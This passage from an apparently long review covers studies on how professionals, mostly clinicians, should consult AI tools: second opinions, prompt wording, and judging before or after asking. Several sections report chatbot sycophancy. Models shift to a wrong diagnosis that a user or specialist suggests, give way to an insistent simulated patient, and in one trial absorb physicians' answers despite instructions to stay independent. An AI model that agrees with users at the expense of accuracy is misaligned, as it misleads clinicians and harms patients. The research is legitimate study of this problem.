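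In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups saw a second opinion on every task. These groups relied too much on the AI less often and too little more often, and both changes were largest when the second opinion came from workers who often disagreed with the AI. Accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The AI was wrong on 5 tasks and right on 15, so the smaller rise applied to three times as many tasks and cancelled the benefit.

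The second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. Two of the four groups that received second opinions were significantly less accurate than the control group.

In the third experiment, 336 people took part, and those outside the control group saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Having the button increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance or improve accuracy. Most people never used it; 31 people (34%) in one group and 44 (39%) in the other requested at least one opinion. Those who did were only slightly more likely to request an opinion when the AI was wrong. In the group where the available opinions mostly agreed with the AI, they requested one on 51% of the tasks where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. In the other group, the figures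 were 43% and 37%.

Lu and colleagues found a more hopeful result in an exploratory analysis of the people who asked. They matched the 31 people who asked in the high-agreement group with similar people in the control group. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% against 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people whose second opinions often contradicted the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

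Matching on age, education and similar traits can't rule out that people who request an opinion are more careful anyway. Lu and colleagues never randomly assigned people to constant or on-request opinions within one experiment, so the results don't show which is better. Participants also spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each film review. Requests were only weakly related to the AI's mistakes, which is the finding most relevant to professionals and resembles the residents' indiscriminate wish for more resources.

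### The case against asking every time

The most obvious drawback of planned querying is the time it takes. In the rheumatology trial, students with the language model took 505 seconds per case and those without it took 287. At 218 extra seconds each, querying the 70 confident cases in the worked example would take more than four hours and prevent about three errors, or roughly 80 minutes per error. If each query took a minute and a half, as a search did in the Welsh hospital study, it would take a little over half an hour to prevent each error. Either would be worth the time to prevent a missed cancer, but not a misspelt variable name.

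Routine also reduces attention. In the example, the tool agrees with the reviewer in about 57 of the 70 confident cases, which gives her reason to skim its replies. Monteiro's residents spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds when told to reconsider it carefully. The time fell partly because they already knew the cases and half of the residents could no longer see the full details, but 17 seconds is still little time to develop a new line of thought.

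Planned querying also exposes the reviewer to more wrong advice. The tool gives 7 wrong answers in the 70 confident cases, and 6.3 of them contradict a correct judgement. Routine second looks can do harm even without a tool. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who had to consider alternatives were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one, which is equivalent to the 50% row in the table. The residents in Monteiro's study did better, perhaps because they knew more medicine. They corrected 16 wrong diagnoses and changed 3 correct ones to wrong ones. A query can give the reviewer new information, which neither exercise did, but the reviewer still has to recognise when that information is wrong. Trials with planted errors measure this ability.

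### Choosing the checkpoints

A reviewer can ask when in doubt and also at a few fixed checkpoints where confident errors are most common or most harmful. Suppose that 20 of the 70 confident cases are of a kind known to mislead reviewers, and that they contain 5 of the 7 errors. If she queries those 20 as well as the doubtful cases, and settles 75% of the disagreements correctly, the total falls to 7 errors. Querying all 70 confident cases would bring it to 6.9.

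Evidence for particular checkpoints is indirect, but error records can suggest where to put them. Evans and colleagues found that, apart from mistakes about tumour subtype, the two most common kinds of confident diagnostic error in breast samples both involved confusing benign lesions with lesions of uncertain potential. A department with that record could require pathologists to query the AI tool before signing off any sample near that boundary, however sure they feel.

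Reviewers may also do better to consult the tool when a case is of a difficult kind than when they feel unsure. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a European study of facial melanoma, participants' accuracy broadly tracked how difficult they rated a lesion, not how confident they felt. The internal medicine residents likewise rated the cases they got wrong as more complex, but they were not significantly more likely to want help with them.

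Sign-off is a good time for a checkpoint because the reviewer has a complete judgement to compare with the tool's, if she recorded it before asking. The checkpoint is most valuable before decisions that nobody will look at again. If the GP refers her patient urgently, the hospital's tests will show whether she was wrong, but if she sends him home with a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, nothing further may happen for months. A practice that wanted to catch missed cancers would do better to require a query before a GP decides not to refer an older patient with new bowel symptoms than before every referral. Similarly, a security team could require a query before an analyst closes an alert as harmless.

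The rule also needs to cover what happens after a disagreement. In the worked example, if the reviewer settled 90% of disagreements correctly instead of 75%, the total would fall from 6.9 errors to about 5, with no extra queries. Lu and colleagues suggest showing people the reasons behind a conflicting opinion, so that they try to work out which side is right instead of taking the conflict as a reason to distrust the AI. For example, the GP might reread the history, order a stool test or ring a colleague before she overrides the tool or changes her own judgment.

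A team that doesn't know where its confident judgements go wrong can consult the tool on a random sample of them and follow up the disagreements. In the example, sampling one in five would prevent less than one error per 100 cases. But over several hundred cases, the team would learn roughly how often its confident judgements are wrong and which kinds of case should have a permanent checkpoint.

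## Does it matter what the reviewer tells the tool and how the question is put?

A reviewer who asks at the right moment can still get a poor answer if she leaves out an important fact or words the question badly. Researchers have offered this as one explanation for a puzzling trial result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases in November and December 2023. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

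The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%.

The researchers had pasted in the full text of each case, with instructions they had refined over several attempts. The physicians had no training in writing prompts and could enter as much or as little as they liked. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested that prompting might explain the gap, and that training or ready-made prompts might narrow it. Physicians who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to support a conclusion.

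*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested the proposed explanations, which also include physicians holding on to their first diagnosis and dismissing correct suggestions. The scoring may have contributed too. Physicians earned points for writing down the findings for and against each diagnosis. GPT-4 can do this in seconds, but a doctor with about nine minutes per case may not bother to do it in full.

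The gap did not appear in a second trial led by Goh, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians answered questions about managing five patients, and they received the information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it.

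The extra time explains little of the gain, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time. Longer answers explain more of it, since adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders did not deduct points for wrong suggestions, which favoured anyone who wrote more. However, a separate analysis found little difference between the groups in potentially harmful answers.

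Physicians therefore matched the model on one kind of task and fell well short of it on another. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the interaction could explain the contrast. It also describes a study in which 20 clinicians diagnosed published cases with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. The clinicians' ten leading diagnoses included the right one in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with ordinary search tools, so assistance can improve diagnosis too. The contrast prompted trials of how doctors and AI should work together, such as *From Tool to Teammate*. A simpler possible explanation was that physicians had told GPT-4 too little.

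### Four ways of entering a case

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined that possibility in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. They first interviewed 22 US physicians between May and July 2024, after each had used GPT-4 on two diagnostic cases and one management case. The physicians described four ways of entering a case, and nine had tried more than one.

Fifteen participants were copy-pasters, who entered the whole case. Some found this easiest, and some expected a fuller question to bring a fuller answer. One called it a "shotgun" approach that produced a long list of diagnoses to start from. Six were selective copy-pasters, who copied only certain parts, such as the laboratory results, because they wanted an answer about those parts or worried that too much text would overwhelm the chatbot. Three of them later pasted in a whole case and found it quicker,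 and the replies seemed more detailed.

Four physicians were summarisers, who described the case in their own words to keep out irrelevant details. One disliked pasting in the full text because it felt like leaving all of the thinking to GPT-4. Another, who had tried both methods, found that GPT-4 picked up details from the full text that the summary had left out. Seven were searchers, who typed a question of no more than a sentence, as they would into a search engine. They often knew how they would answer the case and needed only a few facts. Short questions brought short replies, but two physicians struggled to find a question that produced anything useful.

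Siden and colleagues then sorted the chat logs from both Goh trials into these four types. The logs covered 95 diagnostic cases from 22 physicians and 158 management cases from 42. If a physician used several methods on one case, the researchers counted the one that gave GPT-4 the most content. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common. The researchers had expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher, but no type was associated with higher scores on either kind of case.

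This result weakens the simplest explanation for the gap in the diagnostic trial, which is that physicians gave GPT-4 too few facts. Physicians who pasted in the whole case gave it the same clinical facts as the researchers did. If missing facts had caused most of the gap, these physicians should have done much better than those who used GPT-4 like a search engine.

The physicians chose how to enter each case, so the result doesn't show that the amount of information is unimportant. A physician who recognises the disease may ask one short question about a test, while a colleague who doesn't may paste in everything. Even if pasting helped the second physician a lot, the two might finish with the same score. With 95 diagnostic cases spread over four types, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference.

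We can infer even less about wording from this result. Siden and colleagues also wanted to classify prompt style, such as whether a physician gave the chatbot some context or asked it for a list of diagnoses, but they couldn't identify it reliably in the logs. They didn't check the accuracy of GPT-4's replies or measure how closely the physicians read them. Some copy-pasters may have skimmed past the right diagnosis or received a wrong one.

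Written cases also make it unusually easy to enter everything, because clinicians have already gathered and summarised the facts. A GP seeing a patient has no such text to paste, so she has to choose what to ask and what to type. Barone and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't justify prescribing a single prompting style, and that what clinicians omit, question or accept may matter as much as how much they enter.

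### How a question shapes its answer

What the reviewer leaves out matters because the tool can use only the facts it has. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model's accuracy was 8.3% with radiology images alone and 29.1% with clinical context added.

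A reviewer can also mislead the tool by stating a fact too firmly. Barone and colleagues warn against entering a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one. If the GP types that her patient has irritable bowel syndrome and asks which drug to prescribe, she gives the chatbot little reason to consider cancer. This may be common, since physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment far more often than about diagnosis, and treatment questions usually take the diagnosis for granted.

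Even a reviewer who enters all the facts correctly may reveal which answer she expects. These two versions of the GP's question contain the same facts about the patient:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Leading | A 58-year-old man has had loose stools and some tiredness for five weeks. His father had bowel cancer. I think this is irritable bowel syndrome. Do you agree? |
| Neutral | A 58-year-old man has had loose stools and some tiredness for five weeks. His father had bowel cancer. What are the most likely diagnoses, which findings support or count against each, and which should I rule out first? |

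In the leading version of the question, the reviewer names a diagnosis and asks the tool to confirm it. That is risky because language models are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. In March 2026, Geduk and colleagues put 200 cases of mouth and jaw disease to five chatbots to measure the effect of naming a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers asked about each case in three ways, each time in a new session. The neutral version asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. In one case, the correct answer was ameloblastoma, a jaw tumour, and the wrong suggestion was central giant cell granuloma.

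| Chatbot | Correct, neutral question | Correct, wrong diagnosis suggested | Correct, wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| All five | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% |

Gemini was the most accurate chatbot when the question was neutral, but it lost half of its correct answers when the question included a wrong diagnosis from a specialist. A hospital that chose a tool by its score on neutral questions could therefore choose one that is easily swayed by a wrong suggestion. The chatbots' stated confidence would not have exposed the problem. It fell only from an average of 89.6% in the neutral version to 76.7% in the specialist version, where they were about as confident when wrong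 as when right.

The researchers asked in Turkish, left the chatbots' optional reasoning modes off and recorded one answer per question, so the exact percentages may not hold for other languages, settings or newer models. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because they gave every chatbot the same 200 cases in all three versions.

In the study by Geduk and colleagues, the five chatbots shifted to the wrong diagnosis in an average of 21% of cases after the plain suggestion and 43% after the specialist's. The study suggested only wrong diagnoses. A doctor whose hunches are usually right might make the tool more accurate by naming them, but she would also make its answer less independent of her own judgment.

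The earlier worked example shows what a reviewer could lose if the higher figure applied. She had made 7 errors in 70 confident cases. When she asked neutrally, the tool contradicted her on 6.3 of these errors, and she corrected about 4.7. If she named her conclusion each time and the tool endorsed 3 of the 7 errors, it would contradict her on only 4, and she would correct 3. In the best case, the tool would also stop contradicting her correct judgements, so she would no longer change any of them wrongly, and her total number of errors would be almost unchanged. But the tool would have endorsed 3 of her errors instead of 0.7, and she would have less reason to look at those cases again.

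### What happens when the reviewer argues back

A reviewer who starts with a neutral question can still bias the AI's answers with later ones. Six of the German GP trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed checked an AI's answer by questioning it further. One described telling the AI what they had learned and asking what it thought. If the AI then changes its answer, the trainee may conclude that the first answer was wrong, when the AI may have changed it only to agree with them.

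*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a patient's insistence can change an AI model's diagnosis, using nine models and 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and ranked its top five diagnoses. A second AI, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one.

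Two commercial models current in the autumn of 2026 adopted the patient's diagnosis less often. With the close diagnoses, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, more often to some other disease than to the patient's. Across the models, the leading diagnosis changed more often when a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease than it did with most of the patients who insisted on one. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor test of an answer. Asking which finding would change the diagnosis, or opening a guideline, gives the reviewer something she can check.

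A user's bias seems to affect a model's accuracy more than the length of the conversation does. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), six older models diagnosed 1,273 exam cases. Their accuracy changed by no more than 6 percentage points when an ordinary conversation replaced a single question, but all six became much less accurate when the simulated patient had a biased view of the illness.

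These two experiments used simulated patients, and models may treat a doctor's opinion differently. The results from Geduk and colleagues suggest that models defer more to a specialist. However, Geduk and colleagues also cite a study of five leading models that found an overall sycophancy rate of only 7.1%, with models more sycophantic toward users such as a medical student than toward authority figures. Another study they cite reported a rate of 58% on medical and mathematical tasks. These estimates are too far apart for a single percentage to describe how often a professional will encounter sycophancy.

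No one has found a wording that reliably improves the answers, either. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared four ways of asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, varying the narrator and the emotional tone. The changes affected each chatbot differently, and no version consistently brought a chatbot's answers closer to the specialists' consensus.

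Geduk and colleagues propose some precautions but did not test them. A clinician could begin with a neutral question, record her own judgement and the model's before sharing a candidate diagnosis, and ask the model to challenge the assumptions in her question. The GP could do most of this with little effort by sending the neutral version before mentioning irritable bowel syndrome.

### Chat, recommendation screens and voice

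A complete and neutral question helps only if the reviewer uses the reply. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians work through two complex cases based on real transplant patients with severe infections. Each clinician thought aloud during an online session of about 90 minutes.

The clinicians gave the chatbot detailed information about the patient in 82% of encounters, yet in 86% they used it to look up facts such as a dose or a guideline. In 70%, they scanned the reply for a number or keyword instead of reading it in full. One clinician stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud before asking how to dose vancomycin for a patient with kidney disease, then stopped reading when the dose appeared and ignored the alternative treatments below it.

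These percentages come from at most 24 encounters, and Rahdari and colleagues did not score the clinicians' decisions. Still, the percentages suggest why pasting in a whole case may not raise a physician's score, since the physician might use only one number from the answer.

The first seven clinicians could use the chatbot however they liked. For part of the session, the other five had to write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and stating their question, and then use it as the prompt. These five engaged more critically with the replies. They checked whether the chatbot had understood the main problem, and one objected that its first step should have been to give the patient oxygen. They were different people following closer instructions, so the note may not have caused the difference. But it is easy to try, because doctors write such notes anyway. The GP could use the draft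 of her referral letter as her prompt, as long as it describes the symptoms and does not argue for a diagnosis.

The second group also looked at 14 mock-ups of screens that recommended an antibiotic. These screens don't require the reviewer to write a question, which removes the risk of a leading one but may also give her no chance to add a missing fact. The clinicians preferred designs that showed everything at once, such as side-by-side cards or a diagram of why the system had ruled out each drug. They disliked having to zoom in or open more layers.

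The clinicians also rejected percentages as a way to express uncertainty, and one said that "63% confidence" did not correspond to any decision a doctor makes. Yet the design that drew the most positive reactions gave each antibiotic a numerical score, such as 99 for linezolid. The score was popular because it pointed to a choice, which is also why a busy doctor might accept it without checking. The diagram gives the doctor more to check, such as a claim that one drug doesn't work in the lungs. Rahdari and colleagues recorded which designs clinicians liked, but it would take a trial to show which one helps them catch a wrong recommendation.

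Nobody in the study tried a voice tool, so the findings on voice come only from interviews. Some clinicians liked the idea of software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Spoken answers were less appealing for decisions, because a doctor can't skim them or easily go back to them while reading a chart. One clinician who used a note-taking tool said it sometimes confused the two speakers, so the history included a swollen hand that the patient had never reported. If a doctor pastes such a history into a chatbot, the chatbot may receive her own suspicion as a reported symptom, which would make even a neutrally worded question leading.

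## Should the reviewer judge first or ask first?

A GP gets a more independent answer from the tool if she doesn't tell it what she suspects. She also judges more independently if she reaches her own view before reading the reply.

A reviewer who judges first can see where she and the tool disagree. If the GP puts her patient's cancer risk at 10 in 100 and the tool then returns 30, the gap suggests that one of them has missed something, and she can look for it. If she sees the 30 first and settles on 25, nobody else can tell what she would have said alone, and she may not know either. Patients may also prefer that the doctor judge first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reports vignette experiments in which people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making her own assessment.

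Asking first can save time, because the reviewer doesn't have to reopen a finished decision. It can also widen her list of possibilities while she can still act on it. If a chatbot's answer includes bowel cancer at the start of an appointment, the GP can ask the patient about weight loss and family history then, instead of having to ring him after he has gone home.

### Anchoring on the tool and on oneself

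The GP who asks first may anchor on the tool's 30, and the GP who judges first may anchor on her own 10.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found signs of both among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An image-recognition model gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red flag beside those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the model's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before revealing the output, and could then revise them.

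The ask-first group ended up agreeing with the model on 91% of findings and the judge-first group on 89%. That gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs. When the model flagged a finding, ask-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and judge-first radiologists 65%.

The 60% cut-off gives a sharper test, since a finding at 61% should be only slightly more likely than one at 58%. Ask-first radiologists reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it. Judge-first radiologists reported 40% and 25%. The judge-first group changed almost nothing after seeing the flags, so its 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the ask-first group are a better estimate of the flag's effect. Flags had little effect on findings that needed immediate care, which ask-first radiologists reported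 67% of the time and judge-first radiologists 65%.

The radiologists who judged first were anchored on their own answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the model. Yet the model was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the judge-first group's final answers and 91% for the ask-first group's. Making disagreement visible didn't make radiologists act on it, either. When they reported a finding that the model had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had asked first.

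In the five studies in Rader, Soll and Larrick's *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw advice before making their own estimates adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than those of people who judged first. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that research, reports that people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Both orders produced better decisions than no advice.

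### Suggestions that arrive early

Some of the best evidence for asking first comes from a trial that predates chatbots. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients, starting with some initial information and requesting the rest. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting anything. A second group gave a diagnosis and then saw the other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. A third group had no support.

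The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% compared with no support (plausible range 3% to 66%), and raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Late support raised the odds by 10%, which could easily be chance. The plausible ranges for early and late support overlap, so the evidence that early suggestions are better than none is stronger than the evidence that they are better than late ones.

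The early list named possibilities without choosing between them, and the GPs saw it while they could still ask the patient questions. Trials that give participants all the facts at the start cannot detect that benefit. The experiment *It Depends on the Timing* similarly found that teams developing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion than in the second half. However, the chatbot supplied facts rather than a verdict for the team to accept or reject.

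A reviewer who judges first can still add to her list after consulting the tool. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, an older study, medical students and doctors wrote down their plans for each case before consulting ISABEL, a program that reminds doctors of diagnoses to consider. They then added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and deleted none, but they removed important tests from their plans in 44 episodes.

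### A trial of both orders with a chatbot

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using the same written cases and scoring as the first Goh trial. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians each had an hour to complete up to six cases using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

The 27 physicians in the ask-first group pasted the case into the AI and could read its analysis before writing their own answers. The 43 in the judge-first group answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case with their answers, which they could then keep or revise. In both groups, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then produce a synthesis, a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The judge-first group saw the synthesis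 straight after the AI's analysis, while for the ask-first group it was optional.

| Way of working | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first, then used the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who asked the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the judge-first physicians' own score before they consulted the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Their improvement of about 7 points therefore includes any benefit from a second look at the case. That benefit was probably small, since the residents in Monteiro's study changed few diagnoses when they reconsidered without help. The ask-first group's gain of about 10 points is also measured from the judge-first group's 75%, so it is a difference between two groups of physicians.

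Physicians who asked the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who judged first, but the difference could be chance. The plausible range runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 in favour of asking first, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference under about 10 points. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and next steps, the ask-first group scored 8.9 points higher, and chance is a less likely explanation (the plausible range was 1 to 16). Both groups saw the AI's suggestions before submitting their final answers, so this gap may reflect the judge-first physicians' reluctance to change a plan they had already written. They did use the advice, though, and their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

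The physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI, even though its instructions were to disregard them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group after the trial. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the judge-first cases and 3% of the ask-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, but the result fits the sycophancy experiments, in which chatbots shifted towards a diagnosis mentioned in the question.

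The judge-first physicians in this trial therefore didn't get a fully independent second opinion, and some of the agreement they saw may have been the tool repeating their own view. A reviewer can avoid this by writing her judgement where the tool cannot read it and sending only the facts of the case. People often reveal their own view when they consult human advisers. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people asking for a number included their own between 20% and 50% of the time. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), the same researchers argue that thinking a decision through first makes this mistake more likely, because people's own views then come to mind more easily. Reviewers who are told to judge first therefore also need a rule about what to leave out of the query.

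### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice provide the strongest evidence for judging first, but their results differ on how much of the benefit remains after the reviewer reads the advice.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each participant read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. An invented AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. The judge-first group gave a rating, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The ask-first group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave a final rating on a separate screen.

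In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave the correct rating before seeing it, but only 43.2% were still correct afterward. In the ask-first group, 36.8% gave the correct final rating. The advantage of judging first is therefore 29 percentage points if the judge-first group's initial ratings are used, but only about 6 points if both groups' final ratings are compared, and that smaller difference could be chance.

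Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong assessment outright. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium" when the AI's assessment was on the screen. The wrong advice mostly moved people towards the middle rating. A GP who has to refer her patient or send him home has no middle option, so wrong advice might affect her differently.

A second experiment, in which 260 people rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, had a similar result. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, the average guilt rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen its assessment and 28 among people who had. After both groups had seen the wrong assessments, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the ask-first group were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Judging first preserved an accurate record of what people thought, but it didn't protect their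 final decisions from the AI's errors.

Judging first protected final decisions in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The experiment enrolled 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, and the main comparison used 148 of them. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations in December 2025, and the researcher edited them so that half were sound and half contained a plausible mistake.

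| Advice | Correct final answer, judge-first | Correct final answer, ask-first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, the judge-first teachers did about as well as a group that had no AI. They copied the misleading plan and reason in full in 25.8% of their answers, compared with 46.8% in the ask-first group. They still used sound advice, correcting a wrong answer in 19.5% of the scenarios that included it. Their 1-point disadvantage with sound advice was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger one.

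The two sets of experiments may have had different results because of what people had to write down. The trainee teachers had committed to an action and a reason, which gave them something to compare with the AI's argument. Agudo's participants had recorded only a rating. The teachers also had no "medium" option to fall back on.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) supports that explanation. In this experiment, physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. They were most accurate when AI advice came after an initial diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the clinical information, and least accurate without advice. Those who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. The veterinary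 radiologists, who rarely revised anything, got only a flag and a confidence figure from the AI.

### When time is short

Asking first doesn't always save time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. In the chatbot trial, the ask-first physicians took 631 seconds per case and the judge-first physicians took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six judge-first physicians who had not followed the procedure in every case widened the gap to 92 seconds.

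Whether reviewers judge first or ask first seems to matter more under deadlines. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) gave online participants logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between blocks of puzzles with and without countdown timers. With timers, they took 39 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first and 56 seconds when they answered first. Their average scores were similar, 0.72 and 0.75 out of 1.

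In the second experiment, 316 people each worked either with timers throughout or without them. Without timers, people who saw the advice first did not differ significantly from those who judged first in speed, accuracy or over-reliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and accepted more wrong or inferior recommendations, but the two groups' accuracy was again similar.

Whether the reviewer should judge first or ask first depends on the work. At the speeds and scores from the first experiment, a person who asks first would finish about 31 puzzles in 20 minutes and lose about 9 points to mistakes. One who judges first would finish about 21 and lose about 5. A security team with a queue of minor alerts might accept the extra mistakes to clear more of the queue, but a doctor with one patient to assess gains nothing from being able to handle more cases.

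### Two independent judgements and a tie-breaker

Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person should settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested such a procedure, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie. Neither person has to decide how far to trust the AI.

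Berger and colleagues recombined existing data instead of running a new trial. They used more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, online reviews and predictions of rearrest, among other tasks. The confirmation tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points.

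The advantage came from how the two procedures settled disagreements. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while a tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. Allowing for how often each situation arose, people who saw the advice settled roughly 52% of disagreements correctly and tie-breakers about 62%. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who settled 75% of disagreements correctly gained clearly from extra queries, and one who settled 50% correctly gained nothing.

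When the AI was wrong, the confirmation tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, because the tie-breaker, despite judging independently, often made the same error as the AI. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons involving fake hotel reviews. People could barely tell these from real ones, so a tie-breaker's judgment added little.

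The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its extra accuracy may come from the additional human judgement. A fairer comparison would be with a reviewer who sees the AI's advice and can also call in a colleague when they disagree with it. Whoever the first reviewer was, the procedure did slightly worse than AI advice with a weak tie-breaker and much better with a strong one. A practice could therefore have its most experienced GP break ties, as long as she reads the notes without seeing either answer. The method suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer, but would need adapting for a management plan with several parts.

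### When the order matters most

Judging first improves the reviewer's accuracy when the tool is wrong but may reduce it when the tool is right, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. The table applies the differences observed by Yan and by Fogliato and colleagues to tools with different error rates. The radiology column uses only the findings on which experts tend to agree. For these, judging first raised accuracy by 4 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the model was right.

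| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect of judging first, trainee teachers | Net effect of judging first, veterinary radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 points | −1.7 points |
| 10% | +0.7 points | −1.4 points |
| 30% | +4.2 points | −0.2 points |
| 50% | +7.6 points | +1.0 points |
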